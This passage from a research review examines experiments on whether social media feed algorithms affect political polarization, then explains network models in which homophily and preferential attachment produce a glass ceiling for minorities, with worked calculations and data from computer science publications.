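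The more time people spent with the negative version, however, the more affectively polarized they became, while people who spent longer with the balanced version moved closer together on the issues. But participants chose how long to read, and those who linger over bad news may be more strongly affected by it. This pattern is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

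*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, run on a site the researchers built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos. Some participants got politically balanced recommendations and others got slanted ones, including sequences meant to imitate a rabbit hole. The slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' policy views. Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof now lies with those who say that algorithms polarize.

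These short experiments are good evidence that one sitting with slanted recommendations rarely changes anyone's mind, but they are weaker evidence about longer exposure. A person who visits an unfamiliar site for a survey has no friends there, no favourite presenters and no reason to return the next day. If recommendations persuade people mainly by introducing them to someone they then listen to for months, an experiment with one sitting would not detect the effect.

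### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help, by paying people to stay on one feed. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users, and 4,965 completed the study, which lasted about seven weeks for each person between July and September 2023.

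Before the study began, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, which amounted to two experiments. In one, some of the roughly 1,200 chronological-feed users switched the algorithm on, and in the other, some of the roughly 3,800 algorithmic-feed users switched it off.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
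|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Average agreement with Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no significant effect on the same index (estimate 0.02). A small sample is unlikely to explain this, since three times as many people took part in that half of the study. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

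The researchers used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts in each participant's chronological feed and the first 100 in their algorithmic feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of chronological feeds and 17.1% of algorithmic ones, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both. The algorithmic feeds had a smaller share of posts from news organizations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%).

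The algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, which is close to the opposite of a filter bubble. These posts made up 5.4% of the political content in their chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The effects on opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

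Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and off to the accounts people follow. When someone turns the algorithm on, she sees posts from conservative activists she has never heard of and follows some that she likes. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still sees their posts. A person who has used the algorithm for years already follows such accounts, so switching it off leaves much of the political content she cares about in place. This might also explain why a chronological feed changed so little on Facebook and Instagram.

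The data support several steps of this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. If all participants had used the chronological feed at the end of the study, those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

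It is less clear that following these accounts changed anyone's mind. The posts in the algorithmic feed might have moved people to the right first, and those people might then have followed accounts that suited their new views. The researchers have lists of followed accounts for about half of the participants, and for only 556 of those who began on the chronological feed. Opinions can also outlast their source, so the algorithm could have a lasting effect even if nobody followed anyone new.

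The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between people who had chosen the chronological feed and people who hadn't. Those who had chosen it were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they used X more for news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on these characteristics, the asymmetry remained. But the reweighting could only adjust for characteristics they had measured. People who seek out a setting to turn off the algorithm may want more control over what they read, and might react more strongly when someone else's choices replace their own. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

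The table also shows that 40.9% of people who switched the algorithm on ended up with a negative view of Ukraine's president, close to the 41.0% among those who had been on the algorithmic feed throughout. This would make sense if existing users had gone through the same shift before the study began, but it could also be a coincidence, given how different the two groups were. A better test would be to recruit people who had never used X, give a random half of them the algorithm for some months, and then switch it off for some of that half.

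Another limit is that the researchers had to take most participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly had. The findings also describe X as it was in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought it but a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. The company has since rebuilt its ranking system.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching an algorithm on or off changes everything it does, while a browser extension can change only one feature of the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used an extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign, also without the company's involvement.

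As the feed loaded, a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence, and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the researchers intervened, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw. An earlier version of the article, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes two parallel ten-day experiments. In each, the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days.

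In the first experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds, so this group saw 91% fewer than the comparison group. A day after the experiment ended, the treated group felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension inserted hostile posts that matched the participants' own politics, so the treated group saw 23% more hostile posts. They felt 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party (0.17 to 4.79).

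Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be modest evidence. Together they are more convincing, because reducing and increasing hostile posts moved feelings in opposite directions. Short surveys placed in the feed found similar changes. They also found that people felt less angry and sad while reading when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. These effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

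Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of rising polarization in the United States. That comparison is fair for the size of the change but not for how long it lasts, since they measured it the day after the experiment. Their sample was also selective, because all participants identified as Democrats or Republicans and used X on a computer, and the researchers left out the roughly one in four applicants whose feeds were less than 5% political.

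Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the 2023 paper on feedback loops, led a much longer experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, studied 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They tried five ways of changing a feed, three of which had won a competition among researchers:

| Version | What it did to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
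|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
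| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five versions, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Every version reduced polarization somewhat, and the two bridging versions were not statistically distinguishable, so the table doesn't reliably show which one works best. The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

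Support for political violence did not change, nor did empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news (even among people whose feeds included extra news). Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. They spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X, so the companies would not obviously lose much user attention by making these changes.

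The effect of such a change could be larger, because the extension worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues also expect that if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everybody, politicians and journalists would start writing posts that did well under it. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it in this experiment. The study also ran for six months, but the typical participant took part for less time. The sample includes anyone who kept the extension for a week and answered at least one survey, and the last survey drew only 3,739 responses.

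### Narrowness, political direction and hostility

Piccardi's result doesn't conflict with the finding by Guess and colleagues that changing the feed had no significant political effect, because the two studies changed the feed in different ways. A reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain nonetheless presented Piccardi's result as a direct challenge to that finding.

| Study | Main change to the feed | Change in attitudes |
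|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted instead of balanced videos | Little or none |
| Guess and colleagues | No ranking at all | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, with more conservative posts and more activists | Policy views moved right, feelings about the parties did not move |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | Feelings about the other party moved by 2 to 2.5 degrees |
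| Stray and colleagues | Less hostility, more common ground or more news, depending on the version | The gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees |

The experiments by Nyhan and by Liu come closest to testing Pariser's argument, because they changed how one-sided people's exposure was, and they found the least change in attitudes. On X, the algorithm shifted the content in one political direction, and opinions on policy moved the same way. When researchers changed how hostile the posts were, feelings about the other party changed. People seem to have responded more to what the posts were like than to how narrow a range they came from. However, this pattern comes from comparing six studies that also differ in platform, year and length, and no single study established it.

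Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil posts by 43% but did not change affective polarization. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing hostile posts increases polarization.

The amount of hostility removed may partly explain the difference between the Facebook and X results. Uncivil posts were about 3.2% of Facebook feeds, so a 43% cut removed 1.4 of every 100 posts. Hostile posts were 10.6% of the X feeds, and a 91% cut removed nearly 10 of every 100. Piccardi and colleagues also targeted contempt for the other party and for democratic rules, whereas uncivil posts need not be political. But quantity isn't the whole explanation, because their second experiment added only two or three hostile posts per 100 and had about as large an effect as the first. The increase in untrustworthy political content on Facebook may also have offset some of the benefit there.

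### Whether contact with opponents is worse than isolation

People might become polarized because they hear too much from the other side, although all of this research starts from the suspicion that they hear too little. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) paid a random selection of Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to follow an automated account for a month that reposted messages from politicians, media organizations and commentators on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

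One possible reason is that opinions close to our own attract us and distant ones repel us. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, Araújo (2026) worked out what this would mean for a recommender. In the model, opinions run from −1 to 1. People move towards any opinion less than 0.3 away from their own, ignore opinions between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from anything more distant. Someone at 0.5 therefore drifts towards the centre after reading a post at 0.3 and further out after reading one at −0.5.

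Now suppose the population has split into two camps, one at y and the other at −y, far enough apart to repel each other. The speed at which each camp moves outwards is

speed = 2 × λ × η × p × y

Here λ is the share of people's attention that goes to the platform, η is the strength of the repulsion, and p is the share of the posts they see that come from the other camp. A platform that ignores opinion shows both camps equally, so p is 0.5. With y = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.4, the speed is 0.1. If the platform strongly favours similar opinions, p falls to about 0.018 and the speed to 0.0036. The filter bubble slows the split by a factor of nearly 28 because people see fewer of the posts that repel them.

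If distant opinions don't repel people, the ranking of the platforms reverses. The neutral platform brings people together, and the one that favours similarity preserves echo chambers. Araújo describes the evidence for repulsion as mixed. Some studies of social networks over time support it, but controlled laboratory experiments have found few cases of people moving away from a view they disagree with.

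*How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (Törnberg, 2022) also attributes polarization to contact rather than isolation, but its model doesn't require repulsion. For example, Democrats might hunt and Republicans not hunt in one town, while the reverse is true in another. Hunting is then unrelated to party across the country, and hunters in either town know that hunters elsewhere vote differently. Once everyone goes online, partisans start to adopt the habits of fellow partisans everywhere. If Republicans happen to settle on hunting and Democrats on not hunting, hunting becomes a sign of party. If the same happens with music, cars and churches, the two parties have less and less in common, even though each person only became more like the people they were talking to.

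This process would take years and involve whole populations, so an experiment that changes individual feeds for a few months can't confirm or refute it. Such experiments are better evidence about repulsion, and they give it little support. Nyhan's participants saw more from the other side for three months without becoming more extreme. But most of those extra posts weren't about politics, whereas the accounts in Bail's experiment sent daily messages from the other side's politicians and commentators. Stray and colleagues cite a closer comparison, an experiment in which Levy (2021) asked people on Facebook to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side. Affective polarization fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations.

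A newspaper's reporting may be easier to tolerate than a stream of partisan messages. If so, the tone of the other side's posts matters more than how many of them people see. Piccardi's experiment doesn't settle this, because the hostile posts it added came from the reader's own side. Those participants grew colder towards their opponents without seeing more of their opponents' posts. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to vary the side a post comes from and its tone independently, showing some people more civil posts from opponents, some more hostile ones, and others more of each kind from their own party.

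## The glass-ceiling effect and how a network produces it

Unlike a filter bubble, which limits what a person sees, the glass-ceiling effect makes some people less visible to others. It occurs when a group's share falls at successively higher levels of a ranking. A group might make up 30% of a network's members but only 10% of the best-connected ones. The name comes from the workplace, where it means more than a shortage of women in top positions.

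### The workplace term

Marilyn Loden, who worked in human resources at the New York Telephone Company, used the phrase "invisible glass ceiling" on a panel at a feminist conference in 1978 to describe obstacles such as biased managers, unequal pay and a lack of role models. The other speakers had blamed women's slow progress on low self-esteem and poor preparation for success. WHYY's *Remembering Marilyn Loden, who gave a name to the glass ceiling* (2022) mentions a rival origin, a conversation between two Hewlett-Packard employees in 1979. A Wall Street Journal article popularized the phrase in 1986.

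In 1991 the US Congress created the Federal Glass Ceiling Commission. According to Industrial Management (2016), the commission's chair defined the ceiling as an "unseen, yet unbreachable barrier" that keeps minorities and women from the upper rungs of the corporate ladder, "regardless of their qualifications or achievements".

That last condition is the hardest to check. In *The Glass Ceiling*, a fact sheet for Congress, Levine (2000) reports that women made up 47% of employed Americans in 1999, 11.9% of corporate officers at the 500 largest companies, and 5.1% of those in the very top jobs there. But the same pattern could appear if women had only recently entered the careers that lead to those jobs. Levine calls this the "pipeline" view, on which the shortage will fade as more women reach the middle levels. That could take a long time, since chief executives have usually spent 20 to 25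 years working their way up.

Following people who started together partly avoids this problem. The Federal Glass Ceiling Commission (1995) cites a 1993 survey of Stanford's business school class of 1982. Among these graduates, 15% of the men and 8% of the women were directors, 23% of the men and 10% of the women were vice presidents, and 16% of the men and 2% of the women were chief executives, chairmen or presidents. Men were about twice as likely as women to be directors but eight times as likely to hold the top posts. The survey doesn't show how much of this gap came from discrimination and how much from, say, career breaks to raise children.

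Cotter and colleagues (2001) proposed four criteria that separate a glass ceiling from ordinary inequality:

1. Other job-relevant characteristics, such as education and experience, don't explain the gap between the groups.
2. The gap is larger at higher levels than at lower ones.
3. The groups differ in their chances of advancing, and not only in their present share of the top jobs.
4. The gap grows over the course of a career.

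A company that pays women 10% less at every level treats them unequally, but the pay gap doesn't meet the second criterion for a glass ceiling, which is that inequality must be greater at higher levels. Using this and the other criteria, Cotter and colleagues found a glass ceiling for both white and minority women in the United States, but no evidence of one for African-American men.

*The Glass Ceiling Hypothesis* (Baxter and Wright, 2000) sets a stricter standard, under which the obstacles women face relative to men must increase at each higher level. A constant disadvantage at every promotion would leave few women at the top but would not meet this standard.

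### Three definitions and a network of ten people

The commission's list of barriers included a lack of mentoring and poor access to informal networks. In *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks* (2015), Avin, Mathieu and colleagues investigated whether the way people form ties could produce a ceiling without any difference in ability. They measured success by degree, a person's number of ties, and defined three effects for a network with a minority and a majority:

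- Power inequality means that the minority's average degree stays below the majority's as the network grows.
- A tail glass ceiling compares the number of minority and majority members who have at least k ties. The ratio of minority to majority must tend to zero as the network grows and k rises with it.
- A moment glass ceiling compares the average squared degree of the two groups. It is "strong" if the ratio of minority to majority tends to zero.

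Squaring each person's number of ties gives extra weight to the best-connected people, since one person with ten ties counts as much as a hundred people with one tie each. The tail definition also requires the number of majority members above the bar to keep growing, so a few exceptional people can't decide the result.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the measures with a network of ten people. The six majority members have 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 3 ties, and the four minority members have 7, 5, 3 and 3.

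| Measure | Majority | Minority | Minority ÷ majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Members with at least 4 ties | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average squared degree | 28.7 | 23 | 0.8 |

The minority is somewhat scarcer among people with at least four ties than in the whole network, which has two minority members for every three majority members, a ratio of 0.67. Among people with at least five ties, however, the ratio is again 0.67. No network of ten people can show a glass ceiling in the strict sense, because the definitions describe what happens as a network grows without limit.

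For a network of fixed size, *Minority representation and fairness in network ranking* (2025) measures representation by the minority's share of the top K people, for every K. In the example, the minority has one of the top three places, two of the top five and two of the top six. Representation is proportional if the share is the same at every K.

The ten-person network also shows homophily. Each tie has two ends, and minority members hold 18 of the 48 ends. If the ends were paired at random, about 47% of ties would link the two groups, but only about 33% do.

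### How the network grows

Avin and colleagues use academic mentoring as their main example. Students arrive one at a time, and each picks a mentor:

1. The newcomer belongs to the minority with probability r, which is less than one half.
2. The newcomer draws a possible mentor from the people already in the network. A person with ten ties is ten times as likely to come up as a person with one. This is preferential attachment, the tendency of new ties to go to members who already have many.
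3. If the two belong to the same group, they form a tie. If they belong to different groups, they form a tie with probability ρ, and otherwise the newcomer draws again until a tie forms.

The parameter ρ ranges from 0, where the groups never mix, to 1, where there is no homophily. The model assumes that every student finds a mentor, everyone is equally talented, and nobody leaves. It describes organic growth, with no software suggesting mentors.

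Avin and colleagues prove that if r is between 0 and ½ and ρ is between 0 and 1, the minority suffers power inequality, a tail glass ceiling and a strong moment glass ceiling. This result holds for any starting network. Even if everyone in the network initially belongs to one group, the other group will eventually dominate the top if it makes up most of the newcomers.

They also prove what happens when one condition is missing:

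| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| The groups arrive in equal numbers (r = ½) | No glass ceiling |
| No homophily (ρ = 1) | No glass ceiling |
| Complete segregation (ρ = 0) | No glass ceiling |
| Newcomers draw everyone with equal probability | No strong moment ceiling |

The result in the last row is weaker than the others. Without preferential attachment, minority members still gain ties more slowly than majority members, and a short calculation shows that the minority's share still tends to zero among the members with the most ties. With r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, the minority makes up 30% of all members but 20% of those with at least ten ties. However, only two people in a thousand have that many ties, and practically nobody has a hundred. Preferential attachment is therefore needed for the strong moment ceiling but not for the tail ceiling. It creates a small group of people with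 enormous numbers of ties, from which a minority can be missing.

*Chasm in Hegemony* (2021) finds that in networks where some ties form by preferential attachment and others by equal chance, a tail glass ceiling appears only when homophily affects the preferential-attachment ties. Those ties arrive in proportion to fame, so when professors lose a fixed percentage of them, a famous professor loses far more than an obscure one. A famous professor loses no more equal-chance ties than an obscure one, so that loss hardly matters at the top.

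### Why the same preference hurts only the minority

Homophily in the model is symmetric, because students in both groups turn down mentors from the other group at the same rate. Minority mentors still lose a larger share of their applicants, because most of those applicants come from the majority. With r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, about 70% of the students who approach a minority mentor are from the majority, and 30% of those approaches fail, so she loses 21% of all approaches. A majority mentor loses 9%, because only about 30% of the students who approach her are from the minority, and 30% of those approaches fail.

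Students who don't form a tie draw again, so both mentors recover some of these losses. But draws favour well-connected people, so a mentor with slightly fewer students this year is slightly less likely to be drawn next year, and the remaining difference grows.

### The minority's share of ties

Let α be the minority's share of all tie ends. Draws are in proportion to degree, so any single draw picks a minority member with probability α. A minority newcomer accepts all of these draws and 70% of the others, and therefore ends up with a minority mentor with probability

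α ÷ (α + 0.7 × (1 − α))

For a majority newcomer the probability is

0.7α ÷ (0.7α + 1 − α)

Each new tie adds two ends. One belongs to the newcomer, who is from the minority 30% of the time, and the other to the mentor. The share settles when the new ends arrive in the same proportion as the existing ones:

α = ½ × [0.3 + 0.3 × α ÷ (α + 0.7 × (1 − α)) + 0.7 × 0.7α ÷ (0.7α + 1 − α)]

The solution is about 0.277. At that value, a minority newcomer chooses a minority mentor 35.4% of the time, and a majority newcomer chooses one 21.2% of the time. Overall, 25.4% of newcomers choose a minority mentor (0.3 × 0.354 + 0.7 × 0.212). The average of 30% and 25.4% is 27.7%, which matches the solution.

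The share returns to this level if something disturbs it. If α were 0.3, only 28.8% of new ends would belong to the minority, which would pull α down. If α were 0.2, 24.2% would belong to the minority, which would pull α up.

Since each person brings one tie, the network's average degree is 2. The minority's average is 2 × 0.277 ÷ 0.3 = 1.85, and the majority's is 2.07. This gap of about 10% is power inequality, but it is a poor guide to how few minority members will be at the top.

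### How the share falls towards the top

In a network of T members there are about 2T tie ends, so a member with k ties comes up in any one draw with probability k ÷ 2T. A minority newcomer accepts a draw with probability 0.277 + 0.7 × 0.723 = 0.783, and a majority newcomer with probability 0.7 × 0.277 + 0.723 = 0.917. Dividing by these numbers allows for repeated draws. A minority member's chance of getting the next tie is then

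(k ÷ 2T) × (0.3 ÷ 0.783 + 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.917) = 0.459 × k ÷ T

and a majority member's chance is

(k ÷ 2T) × (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.783 + 0.7 ÷ 0.917) = 0.516 × k ÷ T

Without homophily, both multipliers would be 0.5. A member with multiplier C who joined when the network had s members will have about (T ÷ s)^C ties by the time it has T members. Suppose a typical minority member and a typical majority member join at the same moment. When the network has grown a hundredfold since they joined, the minority member has 8.3 ties and the majority member has 10.8. When it has grown a millionfold, they have about 570 and 1,240.

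To have at least k ties, a member must therefore have joined before the network reached T ÷ k^(1/C) members. The proportion of the group that joined so early is k^(−1/C), and the number of people with exactly k ties falls in proportion to k^(−β), where

β = 1 + 1/C

This kind of distribution is a power law. The exponent β is 1 + 1 ÷ 0.459 = 3.18 for the minority and 1 + 1 ÷ 0.516 = 2.94 for the majority. A higher exponent means that people become scarce more quickly as the number of ties rises. Avin and colleagues reach the same exponents by a full proof that tracks how many people have each number of ties. (Their final formula for the majority swaps two denominators and would give 2.78, but the step before it gives 2.94.)

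The strong moment ceiling arises because the minority's exponent is above 3 and the majority's is below 3. As the network grows, the minority's average squared degree therefore settles at a fixed value while the majority's keeps rising, so the ratio of the minority's average to the majority's tends to zero.

Using the proof's exact distribution, a network of a billion people would look roughly like this:

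| Number of ties | Minority members | Majority members | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 300 million | 700 million | 30% |
| At least 10 | 4.2 million | 14 million | 23% |
| At least 100 | 31,000 | 174,000 | 15% |
| At least 1,000 | 210 | 2,000 | 9% |

Under the theorem, the minority's share tends to zero, but the decline is slow. Each tenfold increase in ties cuts the ratio of minority to majority by a little over 40%, so the minority's share would reach 1% only among people with about 14 million ties. With homophily this mild, the minority in any real network would become steadily rarer among people with more ties but would not disappear.

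Avin and colleagues checked the theory by simulating a network of a million people with the same settings. The fitted exponents were 3.07 for the minority and 2.86 for the majority. Both are a little below the theoretical values, but the gap between them, 0.21, is close to the predicted 0.24. In three other simulated networks, where the theory gives exactly 3 for both groups, the fitted exponents ranged from 2.89 to 2.99, so the fits seem to run low in general.

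Economists have compared the top ends of income distributions in a similar way. INET's *top incomes and the glass ceiling* describes a measure based on how much more steeply men's incomes rise towards the top than women's. In the incomes it discusses, women's share was nine percentage points lower in the top 0.5% than in the top 10% in 1997, and 14 points lower in 2011. The gap may have grown because women progressed in the lower part of that range, rather than because they lost ground at the very top. The same could happen in a network, so a steeper fall in the minority's share doesn't always mean the minority is worse off.

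The model fits Cotter's criteria well. Members have equal ability, the minority's share falls towards the top, minority members have worse chances of advancing, and the gap between people who joined together grows with time. It doesn't meet Baxter and Wright's standard, because the disadvantage is no greater near the top. A minority member gains ties about 89% as fast as a majority member with the same number of ties, whether that number is five or five thousand. Someone looking for especially severe discrimination near the top of such a network would find none, because the ceiling comes from a small disadvantage that is present from the start and whose effects accumulate.

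### Segregation, and when homophily harms a minority

Complete segregation removes the ceiling because it removes the competition between the groups. Minority newcomers, who are 30% of arrivals, all choose minority mentors, who hold 30% of the tie ends. Each group becomes a separate network that grows in the same way, and both exponents are 3. The formulas for the worked example, with r still at 0.3 but different values of ρ, show that the harm is greatest somewhere in between:

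| Probability that a cross-group draw leads to a tie (ρ) | Minority's share of people with at least 100 ties |
|---|---|
| 1 (no homophily) | 30% |
| 0.7 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0 (complete segregation) | 30% |

This is a weak argument for segregation, because degree counts a tie to a powerful person the same as any other. The model therefore doesn't measure what a minority loses when it has no contact with people who control money or jobs.

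*Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2018) studies a closely related model that allows a wider range of group preferences. Newcomers give people in their own group a weight of h and people in the other group a weight of 1 − h, so ρ in the earlier model corresponds to (1 − h) ÷ h. In the example with ρ = 0.7, h is about 0.59. Values of h below 0.5 describe heterophily, a preference for people in the other group, which the model by Avin and colleagues doesn't cover.

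Heterophily helps a minority. If nobody forms ties within their own group, every tie connects a minority member to a majority member, so a minority of 20% holds 50% of the tie ends. The minority then receives all of the much larger majority's attention, and its members are over-represented at the top of the ranking. This advantage shrinks as homophily (h) rises and disappears at h = 0.5.

When h is above 0.5, the minority's share of ties drops below its share of the population. Karimi and colleagues found that minority members' degrees grow most slowly at around h = 0.8 and recover as h approaches 1. By the formulas above, a 30% minority does worst at around h = 0.7. In this middle range, minority members attract few people from the majority and also lose many of their own group's newcomers to popular majority members. Homophily barely affects the majority, whose exponent stays close to 3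 at every level. When the groups are the same size, homophily makes no difference to either group.

The study also reports disproportionate rankings in four real networks: sexual contacts, dating contacts, scientific collaborations and citations. The networks differed in their levels of homophily and heterophily, so a small group is not always underrepresented in the top ranks.

More ties within a minority can reduce its visibility in the whole network, which complicates the advice that its members should support one another. *Stronger together?* (2024) calls this a "homophily trap". In its model, the trap appears when the minority makes up less than 25% of members. A group that small has few people who can offer ties, and each tie inside the group replaces one to the much larger majority. Ties within the minority may still be worth having for the sense of belonging they bring, which a degree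 ranking doesn't measure.

### Women in computer science

Avin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in DBLP, a database of computer science publications. They built a network of 434,232 authors and 389,296 mentoring ties, spanning more than 30 years. DBLP doesn't record who mentored whom or anyone's gender, so they inferred both. According to slides for a talk on the work, *Homophily and the Emergence of a Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, a person could count as someone's mentor only if the two people's first articles appeared more than four years apart. The researchers assigned a gender when a dictionary of first names gave it at least a 90% probability.

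Women made up 21% of the network but less than 15% of the people with at least one student. Their share continued to fall as the number of students rose, though the figures for the very top are based on too few people to be reliable. Women had an average of 1.48 ties and men 1.87. The fitted exponents were 2.91 for women and 2.58 for men. The network also showed homophily. There were 101,607 ties between women and men, 8% fewer than the roughly 110,777 expected from the number of ties each group had, and this difference is far too large to be due to chance.

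The network therefore has every ingredient of the model and the predicted result, but the ingredients don't seem strong enough to produce all of it. By the model's formulas, a network with 21% women would have an 8% shortfall in mixed ties if ρ were about 0.77. The gap between the exponents would then be about 0.28, fairly close to the 0.33 that Avin and colleagues found. But women would make up about 19.5% of people with at least one student, whereas the real figure was below 15%. No value of ρ would bring the model's figure below about 17.6%.

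So something else probably keeps women from becoming mentors in the first place, or makes it look that way. One possible reason is that women's share of the network rose over the period, so the people who had been in it long enough to take on students came disproportionately from years with fewer women. This is Levine's pipeline again, and it would lower women's share of mentors even without homophily. The model leaves it out by keeping r constant.

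The other obvious explanation for the ceiling is that women leave. Nobody leaves in the model, but real researchers do, and Avin and colleagues discuss the "leaky pipeline", in which women leave or slow down their careers more often than men, for example to care for their families. They note that some ways of adding departures to the model produce a ceiling and others don't. The ceiling could also cause departures, since people may leave because they see little chance of reaching the top. It is hard to tell from publication records whether a woman never wanted students or gave up after failing to attract any.

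Several other simplifications limit what the model can explain. Existing members never form new ties with each other, old ties never end, and a popular mentor can take on any number of students. The researchers say the model suits academia better than settings where ties between pairs of people matter less. The model is good evidence that mild, symmetric homophily is enough to create a glass ceiling, but it doesn't show that homophily caused most of the ceiling in computer science.

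Avin and colleagues conclude that people's liking for similar or popular people is hard to change, but that an organization can recruit more minority newcomers or reserve places for them at the top. They prefer recruitment, because equal numbers at entry would remove the cause of the ceiling in their model, whereas reserved places would not. If departures are a large part of the problem, though, better recruitment would fix less than the model suggests.

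### Networks in which ties go one way

Mentoring ties and Facebook friendships join both people equally. On X, or in citations between scientists, one person can follow or cite another who never returns the attention. Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues (2021), in *A Directed, Bi-Populated Preferential Attachment Model*, extended the theory to such networks. At each step, one of three things happens:

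1. With probability p, a new member joins and an existing member follows them.
2. With probability q, a new member joins and follows an existing member.
3. Otherwise, one existing member follows another.

People with many followers are more likely to gain another, and people who follow many accounts are more likely to follow one more. Each group has its own level of homophily, so the groups' preferences no longer have to be symmetric.

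Nettasinghe and colleagues also changed the definition of the ceiling. Some people have many followers only because they follow thousands of accounts and some of those follow back. To allow for this, the researchers divide the number of group members with at least k followers by the number who follow at least k accounts. The minority faces a ceiling if its ratio becomes negligible compared with the majority's as k rises. Both distributions are power laws, which gives an exact condition. There is a ceiling if and only if

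(following exponent − follower exponent) for the minority < (following exponent − follower exponent) for the majority

If neither group has any preference, the two sides are equal and there is no ceiling. The same is true if both groups are completely segregated and existing members never follow one another, much as in the earlier model. The majority can also face a ceiling. If both groups follow only minority members, majority members have no followers.

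The new definition measures something different from the old one. In a network where all ties are mutual, everyone has as many followers as accounts they follow, so there is never a ceiling under the directed definition, even where Avin and colleagues prove that there is one. The directed definition can also exclude a ceiling that most people would recognize. Suppose the follower exponent is 2.6 for the minority and 2.4 for the majority, and the following exponent is 2.8 for both. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so the minority faces a ceiling. If minority members become less likely to follow very large numbers of accounts, so that their following exponent rises to 3.0, both differences are 0.4 and there is no longer a ceiling under this definition. But the follower exponents haven't changed, and the minority's share of the most-followed accounts still tends to zero.

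A companion study, *Emergence of Structural Inequalities in Scientific Citation Networks* (2021), applied the directed model to citation records. It attributes disparities in citations to homophily, preferential attachment, the size of the minority and how often new authors join. The mentoring model lacks the last factor, since every tie in it comes from a newcomer. In a directed network, established members also form ties with one another, and the rate at which new authors join affects how much attention each group receives.

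## What friend and follow suggestions do to a minority's visibility

The growth model by Avin and colleagues produces a glass ceiling without any software that suggests connections. Facebook, X and LinkedIn all suggest people, so the model leaves out one of the ways their networks grow. *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* (Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau, 2018) adds a people recommender to a similar model and proves that it makes the minority even scarcer among the best-connected members.

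### A growth model with suggestions

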